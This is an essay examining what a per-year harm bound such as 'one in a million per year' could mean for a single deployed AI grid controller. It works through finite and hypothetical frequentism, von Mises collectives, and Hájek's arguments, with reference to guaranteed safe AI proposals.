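# Reading "one in a million per year" as an imagined frequency for an AI system deployed once

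## What does "one in a million per year" claim about a system that is deployed once?

According to hypothetical frequentism, a view in the philosophy of probability, the probability of an event is the share of trials in which it would occur if the trials went on forever. A trial is one occasion on which the event could occur, such as a coin toss or a year of operation, and the trials need not take place. A coin melted down after one toss can still have a probability of one half of landing heads, because the claim is about the tosses that would have followed.

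Engineers who certify dangerous machines often state a per-year bound, meaning that the probability of a specified harm within a year of operation is at most a given number. When thousands of copies of a machine are running, an inspector can count the failures to check whether the number is about right. Some researchers now want quantitative bounds on harm for AI systems too, but some of those systems will exist as a single copy and change while they run. Since there are no other copies in which to count failures, it is unclear what "one in a million per year" would mean for such a system, and hypothetical frequentism is one answer.

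### The grid controller

Suppose a country has an AI controller balance its electricity grid by deciding from moment to moment how much power each station and battery feeds in. The country deploys the controller once. The developer updates it every month, and the operator will withdraw it permanently after its first serious harm. Before it goes live, a certifier puts the chance of serious harm at below one in a million per year, a figure used here only for illustration.

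As it stands the claim is too vague to be true or false, so the certificate has to fix three things. The harm is a blackout that leaves at least a million people without power for at least 24 hours, that the controller's commands cause, and that would not have happened with the old human control room in charge. The period is any twelve months at whose start the controller is still in service. The conditions are that weather, demand, equipment faults and cyberattacks stay within ranges listed in the certificate, and that every update goes through the agreed procedure. If H is the harm, S the controller's being in service at the start of the year and C the listed conditions, the bound reads:

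P(H, given S and C) < 10⁻⁶

The bound does not cover a year with a solar storm worse than any on the list. Under the listed conditions, adding the yearly bounds puts the chance of a serious harm within ten years below one in 100,000. This follows from the rules of probability alone, whatever P means.

### What researchers mean by a guarantee

The most developed proposal for certificates of this kind is called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines such a system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee, which three components together produce. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings; for the controller, it would cover power lines, generators, weather and demand. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks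 the system against the specification, relative to the world model, and issues the guarantee. The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, and to err on the side of caution where feasible.

The guarantee can be a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. It can also be a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which is what the grid controller has, or, failing that, an estimate of such a bound that gets better with more computation. Dalrymple and colleagues explain a sound bound as one where the "true probability" is no higher than the verifier's value. The word "true" matters here. Inside a world model a probability is part of the mathematics, and the verifier either calculates it correctly or does not. For the real grid to have a true probability of blackout as well, something outside the model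 has to make it true, and the definition does not settle what. (Whether runs of the world model could themselves do that job is a separate matter.)

In places, Dalrymple and colleagues use frequencies in the same paper. They write that quantitative assessments would let society mandate a level of safety in terms of "the frequency per year of adverse events of certain magnitudes". As a historical example, they note that about a quarter of the bridges Americans built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern failure rate is under 0.4 per cent per decade. The modern rate is at most about 400 in a million per year, and its meaning is clear because there are many bridges to count. They also imagine an autonomous car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles in the same conditions.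 "Probably" is generous, because a car that fails on average once per million miles still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without failing. They also warn that the inference may no longer hold if human drivers start to behave differently around such cars.

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, funds a programme to build guarantees of this type. The programme's first thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), asks for a proof of a "quantitative upper bound on the probability of significantly unsafe consequences" and lists real-time power dispatch among the possible applications. Dalrymple wants the bound to hold for every starting condition in a family of plausible ones, so it must cover the worst of them, not just the average. His worked example sets a limit of 10⁻⁴, or one in ten thousand, on the probability that someone comes to harm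 under the AI controller who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. This limit is not stated per year, but his general form for provable properties does include time. It requires that if one condition holds at time t₀, the probability that another holds at time t₁ lies in a stated range. If t₁ is a year after t₀, this gives a per-year bound.

That worked example would not transfer to a national grid without changes. A controller that halved the number of people hurt in power cuts would almost certainly still move a few cuts to people who would otherwise have kept their supply, and one injury among them would violate the specification. "Doing nothing" is also an odd baseline for a grid, which fails quickly if nobody balances it. For these reasons, the invented certificate sets a threshold of a million people and uses the human control room as its comparison.

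The wording has since become less numerical. The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), gives as an example specification a limit on the probability of harm, measured against what would have happened had the system done nothing, with no figure or time unit. Ammann concedes that a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be out of reach, and proposes learned certificates that a simple program can check. The programme's ambition was greater in ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), where Dalrymple compared the assurances he hoped for with those of nuclear power and passenger aviation. Aviation's numbers are based on thousands of aircraft and decades of accident records, which the grid controller will not have.

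### Which event, and per what?

Even once the meaning of probability is settled, the size of the number depends on which event it describes. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* how much the probability can differ between two readings of the same risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify the event. The probability that a given interaction causes harm is usually low, but the probability that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over users and time.

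The grid controller shows how large the gap can get. Suppose it issues a billion commands a year, about 32 a second, and each command has the same probability q of causing a serious harm, independently of the others. The probability of at least one harm in the year is then 1 − (1 − q)^1,000,000,000, which is close to a billion times q when q is much smaller than one in a billion.

| Probability of serious harm per command | Probability of at least one serious harm per year |
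|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁵ | one in a million |
| 10⁻¹² | one in a thousand |
| 10⁻⁹ | 63 per cent |
| 10⁻⁶ | practically certain |

One in a million per year corresponds to about 10⁻¹⁵ per command. A controller with a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm on each command would, on average, first cause such harm after about nine hours.

Real commands are not independent, because they share software, sensors and weather. For this controller, the conversion still holds on average because the withdrawal rule prevents two harmful commands in the same year. The yearly probability is therefore the sum, over the billion planned commands, of each command's chance of being the one that causes the harm. If the yearly figure is one in a million, the average chance is still 10⁻¹⁵. That average may be a poor guide to any particular command, since a few thousand commands during one winter storm could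 account for nearly all of the risk. If a system stays in service after a harm and its harms come in clusters, a yearly probability of one in a million is compatible with anything from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁶ per interaction.

Gasiola and colleagues worry that companies will pick whichever interpretation makes their system look safest, a practice they call "risk hacking". The table gives this worry some support, since a developer could advertise a one-in-a-billion risk per command for a controller that is more likely than not to black out the country within the year. A bound is therefore close to worthless unless it specifies an event and a time unit. From here on, a trial is one year of operation.

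### Counting the years that happen

Once the trial is fixed, the simplest way to give the number a meaning is to count. Finite frequentism is the view that an event's probability is its relative frequency, the number of actual trials in which it occurs divided by the total number of actual trials. The philosopher Alan Hájek (1997) argues against this view in *"Mises Redux" – Redux*. He states it as the claim that the probability of an attribute A in a finite reference class B, the set of trials counted, is the "relative frequency of actual occurrences of A within B".

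Suppose the frequency is the fraction of the controller's actual years of operation in which a serious harm occurs. After ten years without harm, it is 0. If the only harm comes in the tenth year, it is 1/10. If the harm comes in the third year and the operator then withdraws the controller, it stays at 1/3. Ten years or less of operation cannot produce a frequency of 10⁻⁶, or any other value between 0 and 1/10. The smallest frequency above zero that n years can produce is 1/n, so one in a million would take a million years of operation.

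If the figure is an actual frequency, and the certificate states only an upper bound, as a defender might answer, then "below one in a million per year" is true of any service life shorter than a million years if no serious harm occurs, and false if one does. "Below one in a thousand per year" works the same way for any service life shorter than a thousand years. For a controller that runs for ten years, both certificates would therefore make the same claim, that nothing will go badly wrong, though their figures differ by a factor of a thousand. A reckless design that got lucky would have a probability of zero, while a careful design whose service ended with a single disaster in its third year would have a probability of one third. Over a single year the only possible values are 0 and 1, which is why philosophers speak of the problem of the single case.

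Counting each command as a trial does not solve the problem with this view. Ten years contain ten billion commands, so the frequency per command can be very small, but it is the frequency of a different event. Converting it into a yearly figure requires an assumption about how the outcomes of different commands depend on one another, and counting this controller's harms does not provide that assumption. A wider reference class, such as all industrial control software, would supply more trials, but it would raise a dispute over which machines are similar enough to belong in it.

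Gasiola and colleagues point out a practical danger as well: if an event that has not yet occurred in the data counts as having probability zero, companies have a reason to collect little data. Counting is still useful. In *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*, Steeger quotes Hájek's slogan for finite frequentism, "good methodology, bad analysis", meaning that observed frequencies are good evidence about a probability but are not the probability itself.

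### Counting the years that would happen

Hypothetical frequentism still defines probability as a relative frequency, but it doesn't require the trials to take place. In *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism* (2009), Hájek formulates it as the claim that an attribute A has probability p in a reference class B if and only if the limit of A's relative frequency in B "would be p if there were an infinite sequence of B's". The limit, or limiting relative frequency, is the value that the relative frequency approaches as the trials continue without end. Let f(n) be the share of the first n years that contain a serious harm. The limit is p if, for any margin, however narrow, f(n) eventually stays within that margin of p.

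Applied to the controller, the certificate now means that if there were infinitely many years of operation under the listed conditions, the share of years with a serious harm would settle at a value below one in a million. Nearly all of these years are imagined so that a frequency can exist. Hájek rejects this view too, with another fifteen arguments, but it does fix the defect that ruled out the finite version. The limiting share can take any value from 0 to 1, so one in a million and one in a thousand are different claims again. Luck in the actual years also no longer determines whether the claim is true, since a serious harm in the third year is compatible with a tiny limit and ten years without one are compatible with a large limit.

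The idea comes naturally to engineers. Someone who tests a batch of valves already treats the observed failure rate as an estimate of what a longer test would show, and the infinite sequence is that longer test continued forever. The number is also a property of the machine and its surroundings, so two assessors who disagree about it cannot both be right, which is what a regulator wants from a safety limit. The formulas also make the sequence easy to imagine. In the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple writes the probability of harm as an average over the ways the unknown circumstances could turn out. A reader who has worked with simulations will imagine running the same year many times, with different weather and faults each time, and counting the blackouts.

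Other readings of the number don't require a sequence. On the propensity reading, the probability measures a physical disposition of the controller and the grid to produce a blackout, which they have even if they run for only one year. On the degree-of-belief reading, it measures how strongly a person, or a reasonable person with the available evidence, expects a blackout.

The frequency reading needs a sequence of imagined years, and the controller's own history cannot provide it, however far we imagine that history continuing. The withdrawal rule ends the history at the first serious harm, so it can contain at most one harmful year. Each imagined year must therefore begin with a controller in service, including the years that follow a disaster.

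## What is a von Mises collective, and can one system's years form one?

The bound on the grid controller requires a sequence of imagined years, but not every sequence is suitable. The share of harmful years might never approach a limit, or it might approach one while the harms follow a predictable pattern. In 1919, the mathematician Richard von Mises tried to state exactly which sequences have probabilities. He called such a sequence a collective and required two properties, convergence and randomness.

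### The two axioms

Write 1 for a year with a serious harm and 0 for a year without one, so that the years become a sequence x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on. The axiom of convergence says that this limit exists:

P(harm) = lim (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n, as n → ∞

The fraction is the share of harmful years among the first n. Real sequences are finite. Von Mises answered this objection in *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1941) by arguing that real straight lines are finite too, yet geometry uses infinite ones and could not define parallels without them.

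Convergence alone lets in sequences that are clearly not random. Suppose a coin alternates heads, tails, heads, tails, forever. After an even number of tosses, the share of heads is exactly 1/2. After an odd number n, it exceeds 1/2 by 1/(2n), which approaches zero as n grows, so the limit is 1/2. But if we keep only the odd-numbered tosses, every one is heads and the limit is 1, so a gambler who noticed the pattern would never lose a bet.

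The axiom of randomness excludes such sequences. A place selection is a rule that picks trials out of a sequence without using the outcome of the trial picked, and the axiom requires the limit to stay the same in every infinite subsequence that a place selection produces. Von Mises writes the rule as a series of functions sₙ(x₁, …, xₙ₋₁), where sₙ depends only on the earlier outcomes and is 1 if the rule keeps the nth trial and 0 if it skips it. "Take the tosses whose number is prime" is a place selection, and so is "take each toss that follows nine heads in a row", which a gambler might use if he thinks tails are due. "Take the tosses that land heads" is not a place selection, because it uses the outcome of the toss it picks. The alternating coin fails the axiom because "take the odd tosses" changes its limit from 1/2 to 1.

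Von Mises also called the axiom the principle of the excluded gambling system. He compared it to the conservation of energy because both rule out something people have often tried, beating the casino or building a perpetual motion machine.

The axiom also explains why we can multiply probabilities. Suppose heads has probability p in a collective, and we group the tosses in pairs, the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The odd tosses are a place selection, so a share p of the pairs begins with heads. The even tosses that follow heads are another place selection, so a share p of those pairs also ends with heads. The share of pairs with two heads is therefore p × p. The alternating coin never produces such a pair, although multiplying 1/2 by 1/2 gives 1/4. *Roots of Randomness*, a chapter by the logician Michiel van Lambalgen, concludes more generally that anyone who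 reads probabilities as limiting frequencies and multiplies them for successive trials is assuming that the trials behave like a collective, at least as far as that calculation requires.

### The collective comes first

Von Mises's maxim was "first the collective, then the probability". A probability is always the probability of an attribute within some collective, and without a collective the number doesn't refer to anything. *Why Read "Probability, Statistics and Truth" by Richard von Mises Now* (Yap, 2022) retells his best-known illustration, which comes from life insurance. Of all the men who took out insurance before the age of forty, after a full medical examination and at the normal premium, a fraction of 0.011 died in their forty-first year. That figure is an estimate for the group. Von Mises called it "utter nonsense" to say that Mr X, a forty-year-old member of the group, has a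 probability of 0.011 of dying within the year. If Mr X is married, he also belongs to the smaller group of married men, and he belongs to a larger group that includes similar women. These groups may have very different death rates, and there is no reason to treat any one of them as his own probability of dying.

An insurer could try to find Mr X's own rate by narrowing the group until it matched him in every respect. Von Mises answered that the narrowing would end only when it left "this individual alone". The blog post *von Mises* (2014), on his first chapter, objects that a description fitting only one living person could still fit an endless series of possible people, so the insurer lacks only data. Von Mises would then have to say whether the members of a collective must exist or need only be possible. Hypothetical frequentists accept merely possible members, so they cannot rule out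 the grid controller just because there is only one.

The philosopher C. D. Broad reviewed von Mises's book in *Critical Notices* (1937). He thought the argument from rival groups was unnecessary, because von Mises's definition already makes the probability of a particular event meaningless. He also thought the argument would not trouble people who do assign probabilities to particular events. They can say that a man's probability of surviving the year, relative to the information that he is an Englishman of forty and nothing else, is measured by how often such men survive.

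On von Mises's view, "this controller has less than a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm next year" has no meaning as it stands. The certifier could say only that the limiting frequency of serious harm is below one in a million in a stated collective of controller-years that includes next year. The number is objective once the certifier specifies the collective, but two assessors who choose different collectives can give different figures without contradicting each other.

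Von Mises accepted probabilities for a single object. He called the probability of throwing a six a physical property of the die, like its weight, and a die can be the only one of its kind. Unlike Mr X, though, a die can be put through a long series of trials. Broad noticed that a man can die only once, and he doubted that anyone could extend the class of men who turn forty in a given year to infinity as one might extend the throws of a die. The controller runs year after year, as a die can be thrown repeatedly, but under the withdrawal rule it can cause a serious harm only once. So only its imagined years can resemble throws of a die, and only if they satisfy both axioms.

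### Which selection rules count?

Whether a sequence satisfies the second axiom depends on which rules count as place selections. Early critics argued that the axiom was inconsistent. Suppose every way of picking infinitely many places counts. One of these ways picks exactly the places where the coin landed heads, so the limiting frequency of heads in that subsequence is 1, whatever it was in the full sequence. No collective could then have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and any probability below a bound of one in a million would have to be zero.

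The mathematician Erich Kamke made this argument in a report to the German mathematicians' association, and Maurice Fréchet repeated it at a conference in Geneva in 1937. Von Mises replied that such a list uses the outcomes in the most blatant way possible, and van Lambalgen agrees with him. Kamke assumed that the list already exists among all the other sets of numbers, while von Mises thought of a collective as something like a series of throws, whose outcomes nobody has in advance. His reply removes the contradiction but leaves the phrase "without using the outcome" rather vague.

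Abraham Wald then showed that the theory is consistent if the rules form a countable list, meaning one that we can number first, second, third and so on. For any such list and any limit p, there are infinitely many sequences that have the limit p and keep it under every rule on the list. There is a short way to see why. Consider independent tosses of a coin with probability p of heads. The tosses that a rule picks are again independent with the same p, so the sequences in which the rule changes the limit have total probability zero. Countably many exceptions of probability zero still add up to zero, which leaves plenty of sequences that pass. (The probabilities in this proof only measure sets of sequences, so the argument isn't circular.)

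This satisfied von Mises, since no calculation uses more than countably many rules. In his later work he assumed, for each problem, that the collective was insensitive to the rules that problem required. Wald's theorem shows that this cannot lead to a contradiction. It doesn't determine which rules belong on the list, and it gives no reason to think that any real series of tosses, let alone of controller-years, would be insensitive to them. Van Lambalgen adds that the tosses come out the same whichever calculation someone later makes with them, so if they are suitable for every calculation, they must be insensitive to the rules of all calculations at once.

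In 1940 Alonzo Church proposed allowing exactly those rules that a computer program could follow, given the trial's number and the outcomes so far. This list is fixed, so nobody has to choose rules to fit the problem, and because there are only countably many programs, Wald's theorem guarantees that suitable sequences exist. But the list omits many reasonable rules. "Keep a toss of this coin whenever a second coin lands heads" is not on it, because no program can work out how the second coin will land. Nobody expects this rule to change the frequency, and the usual calculation for two coins assumes that it doesn't. Van Lambalgen cares most about whether the process that picks the trials is physically independent of the process that produces the outcomes. Rules that a program can follow usually meet this condition, but so do many other rules.

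Jean Ville found a different flaw in von Mises's definition. For any countable list of selection rules, he could construct a sequence in which the share of heads tends to 1/2 in every subsequence the rules select, yet the running share in the full sequence never falls below 1/2. Tosses of a fair coin would almost certainly not behave like this, because the lead would keep switching between heads and tails.

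A gambler can exploit Ville's sequence by staking one pound on heads at every toss, at even odds. Heads never fall behind tails, so the gambler never has less than at the start. The winnings in pounds equal the lead of heads over tails, and they grow without limit provided the list includes the rules "take the tosses made when heads lead by exactly k". If the lead kept falling back to some lowest value k, heads would have to come next every time, and the rule for that k would select only heads. This is impossible because the limiting frequency of heads among the tosses that rule selects is one half.

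So von Mises's axioms do not exclude every successful gambling system, although he had hoped they would. Fréchet considered this a serious defect. Von Mises accepted the theorem but did not regard it as an objection, and van Lambalgen defends him by arguing that the usual laws about finite runs of trials still follow from the axioms. Ville's result matters little for a safety certificate, which gives a limiting frequency. That frequency remains 1/2 in Ville's example, and the gambler's average winnings per toss shrink to zero.

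### The controller's successive years

Suppose the controller's imagined years are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and every fifth year follows a major redesign that replaces most of the software. Suppose also that, in the long run, a serious harm occurs in 4 in a million of the years that follow a redesign and in 0.2 in a million of the others. The limit for the whole sequence is then 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.96 in a million, which is within the certified bound.

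The rule "take the years that follow a major redesign" depends only on the year's number here, so it is a place selection even by Church's narrow standard. It raises the limiting frequency from 0.96 to 4 in a million, so the axiom of randomness fails. The controller's years therefore do not form a collective, and 0.96 in a million is not a probability in von Mises's sense.

Real redesigns don't follow a calendar. Suppose instead that they arrive irregularly, as if someone threw a die each year to decide, but still account for a fifth of the years. The sequence of harms will then look random to someone who has only the record of harms, but someone who also has the update log can pick out the dangerous years before they begin. Picking years this way doesn't use their outcomes, so it counts as a place selection in von Mises's original wording, and the collective fails again.

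A defender of the certificate could appeal to van Lambalgen's point about independence. Redesigns help cause the harm, so choosing years by redesign is not independent of the outcomes and perhaps should not count. One of von Mises's examples, which Broad reports, suggests that he would have disagreed. It pairs each day's 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. readings of some weather measurement. If at every full moon a certain value in one reading forces the same value in the other, the pairs do not form a collective, even though their frequencies have limits. Von Mises ruled the sequence out even though the moon was part of the cause. The example isn't decisive, since full moons can be predicted from the calendar, but a certificate that relies on a collective has to state what information a selection rule may use.

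A sequence can form a collective even if the underlying probability changes over time. Van Lambalgen imagines a casino that issues a new coin each day, always biased slightly in the casino's favour, with the bias shrinking towards zero. A state inspector tosses each day's coin once and records the result. The inspector's record will very probably pass all of Church's rules with the limit 1/2, although the coin was unfair every day. The record is evidence about one toss a day over many days, but not about many tosses on the same day. In the same way, if a controller's hazard rate (its probability of harm per unit of time) falls towards a steady low value, its years can form a collective, however dangerous the first ones were.

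This is a problem for a certificate, because the country may get only the early years. The quotation page *Richard von Mises* (2019) reprints a passage in which von Mises allows only partial sequences that, like the original, can be extended indefinitely. The first ten years are not such a sequence, so the axiom of randomness guarantees nothing about the frequency of harm in the controller's actual service life.

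In the closing summary of *Probability, Statistics and Truth*, von Mises writes that successive observations of a physical system as it evolves "do not directly form a collective". He thought his theory could still deal with them through Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next step depend on the system's present state. For a pump that alternates between working and being under repair, an engineer can collect all the occasions on which it was working and see what happened next. Those occasions may form a collective even if the full history does not. A controller that changes every month rarely returns to an earlier state, so an exact description of its state might apply only once. To group many occasions together, someone has to choose a rougher description, such as "recently redesigned".

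Evidence is also a problem. Broad asked how anyone could get from a finite number of throws to a limit in an infinite sequence, and then to the claim that no selection rule would change that limit. He suspected that this inference needs principles of probability in another sense. For dice and roulette, von Mises could at least point to the experience of gamblers, casinos and lotteries. Van Lambalgen stresses that the axioms idealise what does happen in long series like these, not what could happen. The controller will supply perhaps ten years of records, so hypothetical frequentism has to rely on imagined years, whereas von Mises relied on observed trials. Hájek doubts that there is any fact about what an endless run of such years would show.

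### Settling for convergence

The certifier could drop the axiom of randomness and require only that the share of harmful years converges, as Steeger does. Von Mises allowed for such limits but called them "chances", keeping "probability" for collectives.

Some of the arithmetic still holds, including the ten-year bound of one in 100,000. The share of ten-year blocks with at least one harmful year cannot exceed ten times the yearly share, however the harmful years are arranged.

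Convergence alone does not justify multiplying yearly probabilities to find how often serious harm occurs in two consecutive years. In a collective with a yearly probability of 0.96 in a million, about one pair of consecutive years in a trillion would have a serious harm in both years. If the yearly frequency only converges, the harmful years could always come in pairs, and the share of pairs with harm in both years could be 0.96 in a million, about a million times higher. An operator who used the multiplied figure to decide how much emergency equipment to replace after a disaster could be badly unprepared for the following year.

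The more serious loss is that the certificate's figure may not apply to the year the operator faces. In a collective, no place selection can pick out a class of years with a higher limit, so the single figure applies to every class selected this way. A chance is only an average over the whole sequence. If the developer has just finished a redesign, the operator needs to know about the 4 in a million, and a certified figure of "below one in a million" is misleading.

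The remedy in von Mises's theory is to treat the redesign years and the other years as separate collectives, each with its own probability, if each passes the test. The certified bound then holds for the other years but fails for the redesign years. But some redesigns are larger than others, and some go live in midwinter, when demand is highest. Either difference could split the years again and change the probability, just as each new fact about Mr X moved him into a group with a different death rate.

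## Is there a fact about what an endless run would show?

If the certifier has settled which years to count, then on the frequency reading the bound on the grid controller is a claim about the share of those years that would contain a serious harm if they went on forever. They won't, and Hájek argues that there is no fact about what would happen if they did. Eight of his fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism are about the endless run itself. The rest concern matters such as events that can happen only once and a dart player who improves with practice.

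### Ten years of records

Hájek first objects that hypothetical frequentism gives up what made frequencies attractive to empiricists, which is that anyone can observe them, for example by tossing a coin and counting the heads. Nobody can observe a limit, even with better instruments, because every finite record is compatible with every limit from 0 to 1. After ten billion harmless years, the controller's share of harmful years could still tend to one half.

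A limit also implies nothing about any finite stretch of years. A controller that blacked out the country every year for its first million years and never again would satisfy the bound, because its limiting share of harmful years is zero.

Hájek considers repairing the view by giving probabilities only to attributes whose frequencies settle quickly. The frequentist chooses a margin and a number of trials, and requires the frequency to stay within that margin of its limit after that many trials. In many endless sequences of coin tosses, for example, the frequency of heads never strays more than 0.1 from one half after the 100th toss, so the first 100 tosses are a good guide to the rest. Hájek objects that many more attributes would then have no probability, and that we would have to find out whether an attribute has one.

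The repair works even less well for very small probabilities. Suppose N is ten years, so that the controller's records can serve as evidence, and the margin is one in a million. If the limit is below one in a million, the share must stay below two in a million at every point after the tenth year. But a single harm by year n makes the share at least 1/n. The repair would therefore require half a million years without serious harm, which is more than the certificate states.

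Defining a quantity as a limit is not in itself a problem. Velocity is defined that way, and we know the velocities of cars well enough. Hájek thinks limiting frequencies are unknowable in a much stronger sense than velocities are, partly because there is no fact about them to know. Steeger disputes this contrast in *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations*.

Hájek's second argument concerns the world in which the endless run would happen. Infinitely many radium atoms would require an infinite amount of matter, but our universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An endless series of tosses requires a coin that never wears out and someone who can toss it forever. Endless years of grid control require a country that never stops using electricity and a Sun that never burns out. He suspects that such worlds would have different laws of nature. If chances depend on the laws, frequencies in those worlds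 may be no guide to the chances in ours.

He also asks why we are confident about the endless run. We expect half the tosses to land heads because the actual coin is symmetrical and because similar coins have behaved that way. An engineer who expects few blackouts relies on the controller's design, its tests and the records of similar equipment. These are all facts about our world, and the endless run seems to add nothing to them.

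Hájek rejects the defence that the endless run is an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless plane, because hypothetical frequentism is meant as a definition of probability. It makes the probability for the coin in his pocket depend on what a very different coin would do, and calling the second coin an idealisation does not make claims about the two coins equivalent. This seems right for a definition, but it is a weaker objection to an engineer who only wants to picture a very long run, since a billion years at one in a million per year would already contain about a thousand harmful years. For the frequentist, the endless run's distance from reality is a smaller problem than its lack of a definite outcome.

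### The year that never takes place

Suppose someone tosses a coin once, it lands heads, and nobody ever tosses it again. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey wrote in *Mises Redux* (1992) that "there is no telling" how a second toss would have landed, and that this is what probability is all about. He compared asking how it would have landed to asking for the mass of a tenth planet. Hájek, whose third argument this is, thinks the coin question is worse, because the planet question could at least have an answer, and astronomers might point to nearby matter that would settle it. Anyone who insists that the second toss would have landed heads denies that the outcome was a matter of chance.

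Even if a controller's software is deterministic, there may be no fact about what it would do in a further year, because a deterministic system has a definite outcome only if its starting conditions are definite. Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), quotes Dorothy Edgington's point that even if tossing a coin is a deterministic process, "suppose you had tossed it" leaves open exactly how you would have tossed it. Similarly, "suppose the controller had run for another year" leaves open the weather and which transformers would have failed, and the certificate's listed ranges allow many combinations of these.

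The frequentist can grant all this, because the definition needs only the share of heads in the long run. Even if there is no fact about how any single toss that never happens would have landed, the frequentist can say there is a fact about the limit, because every relevant way of continuing the tosses has the same limit. To say which continuations are relevant, the frequentist can use the standard account of "would" claims, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Roughly, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours among those where A holds. The frequentist then claims that half the tosses land heads in the most similar worlds where someone tosses a fair coin forever, because worlds with another limit contain something anomalous that makes them less similar to ours.

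Hájek asks us to imagine 1,000 actual tosses, of which 471 land heads. This result is consistent with a fair coin, which gives exactly 500 heads only about one time in forty. It is unclear why the share of heads should tend to 0.5 in the nearest endless worlds, since a limit of 0.471 would continue what the coin has actually done. If the frequentist points to the coin's symmetry, they are relying on a physical feature of the coin, as the propensity theory does. If the reason is that 0.471 is roughly a half, they are relying on the actual frequency and have no justification for rounding it. If the reason is that one half makes for a simpler overall theory of the world, they are relying on Lewis's rival account of chance. In each case, the probability rests on something other than the endless run.

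The difficulty is greater for the controller. After ten harmless years, the continuation most like the record is one in which serious harm never occurs. A reckless design with a lucky first decade would then have a zero probability of serious harm. The certifier will want to say that the reckless design would have failed more often in the long run, but the obvious reason for saying so is that it is badly designed, which the certifier can establish without appealing to an endless run.

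Hájek also argues that the frequentist's "would" is too strong. If each toss is a matter of chance, the share of heads might not tend to one half, and he takes "it might not" to contradict "it would". His slogan in the 2025 paper is "Chance undermines 'would'!" He now wants to replace the nearest-worlds approach with one that uses conditional chances.

Philosophers disagree about the slogan. Kocurek, in *Does Chance Undermine Would?*, notes that one could use the same argument against facts about the future, yet Hájek doesn't think it's a mistake to believe there is a fact about how a coin will land tomorrow. Hájek answers that a claim about tomorrow eventually faces a "moment of reckoning", whereas a claim about a toss that never happens does not. Kocurek accepts the difference but doubts that it matters, and concludes that claims of the second kind are unsettled, not false. Schwarz, who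 discusses Kocurek's paper, also denies that chance and truth exclude each other, since there is nothing odd about saying that a coin landed heads and that there was a chance it wouldn't.

For a regulator, a certificate whose truth is unsettled is little better than a false one. The certifier also can't say that each imagined year "would" be harmless just because harm is so improbable. Kocurek argues against this kind of inference using a heavily biased coin, and the argument also applies to the controller. Suppose each imagined year has a 999,999 in a million chance of being harmless, independently of the others, and suppose this is high enough to make "it would be harmless" true. Then a billion of these claims together imply that a billion years would pass without serious harm, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

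The claim about the limit is easier to defend. If the years are independent and each has the same probability p of harm, the chance that the share tends to anything other than p is exactly zero. The principle that Kocurek extracts from Hájek makes a "would" claim false only when there is some chance above zero that it fails, so it doesn't rule out the claim about the limit. Hájek can reject that claim too only if a run of zero probability might still occur.

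### Runs that go wrong

Hájek's fifth and sixth arguments describe such runs. In one of them, a fair coin produces blocks that keep doubling in length:

HT HHTT HHHHTTTT HHHHHHHHTTTTTTTT …

The share of heads climbs to about 2/3 by the end of each long run of heads and falls back to 1/2 by the end of the tails that follow. It never settles to a limit, so the frequentist has to say that heads has no probability, even though the coin is fair by assumption.

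In another run, the coin lands heads every time, and the limit is 1. The frequentist might accept this and say that the coin wasn't fair after all. Hájek then adds some tails, scattered irregularly and becoming ever rarer. The limit is still 1, although the coin can land either way. Every number from 0 to 1 is the limit of some endless run.

So a carefully built controller could cause a serious harm in every year of its endless run, and a recklessly built one could cause none. The move to imagined years was supposed to keep luck from determining whether a certificate is true, but luck in the imagined years can still determine it.

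A strict frequentist could object that Hájek has no right to assume a fair coin. If probability is the limiting frequency, then a coin that would land heads forever has a probability of 1 for heads, whatever its shape. This view is consistent but hard to accept, because it implies that two identical controllers on identical grids could have different probabilities of harm, and that no inspection of either machine could reveal the difference.

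Most frequentists would instead say that such runs can safely be ignored, and they have a famous theorem to cite. The strong law of large numbers is about trials that are independent and all have the same probability p of a given outcome. If f(n) is the share of the first n trials with that outcome, then:

Pr( f(n) → p as n → ∞ ) = 1

The proof relies on how quickly large deviations become improbable. For any margin, say 0.01, the probability that f(n) differs from p by more than the margin shrinks so fast as n grows that the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite. So, with probability one, only finitely many of the f(n) lie outside the margin. The same holds for margins of 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, so f(n) converges to p with probability one, and the badly behaved runs together have probability zero. For this reason Pruss (2012), in *Defending infinitary frequentism from some arguments*,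 thinks that a frequentist can accept the fifth and sixth arguments.

One of Hájek's two main replies is that zero probability doesn't distinguish badly behaved runs from well-behaved ones. Any particular sequence of n tosses of a fair coin has probability 1/2ⁿ, which tends to zero as n grows, so every individual endless run has probability zero, however well mixed it looks. Yet if someone did toss the coin forever, one of these runs would have to occur. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the frequentist, because the well-behaved runs together still have probability one and the badly behaved runs together have probability zero.

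The other reply, that the appeal to the theorem is circular, is more damaging. The theorem uses the notion of probability in p itself, in independence (which means that the probability of several outcomes together is the product of their separate probabilities), and in Pr, the probability of one that it assigns to convergence. Someone who uses the theorem to explain what probability means has to explain all three without assuming that notion.

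If p is defined as the limiting frequency, then the share converges to p trivially. Hájek jokes that the strong law of large numbers would then have a one-line proof. Mathematicians also claim convergence only with probability one, which would be strange if the definition made it certain.

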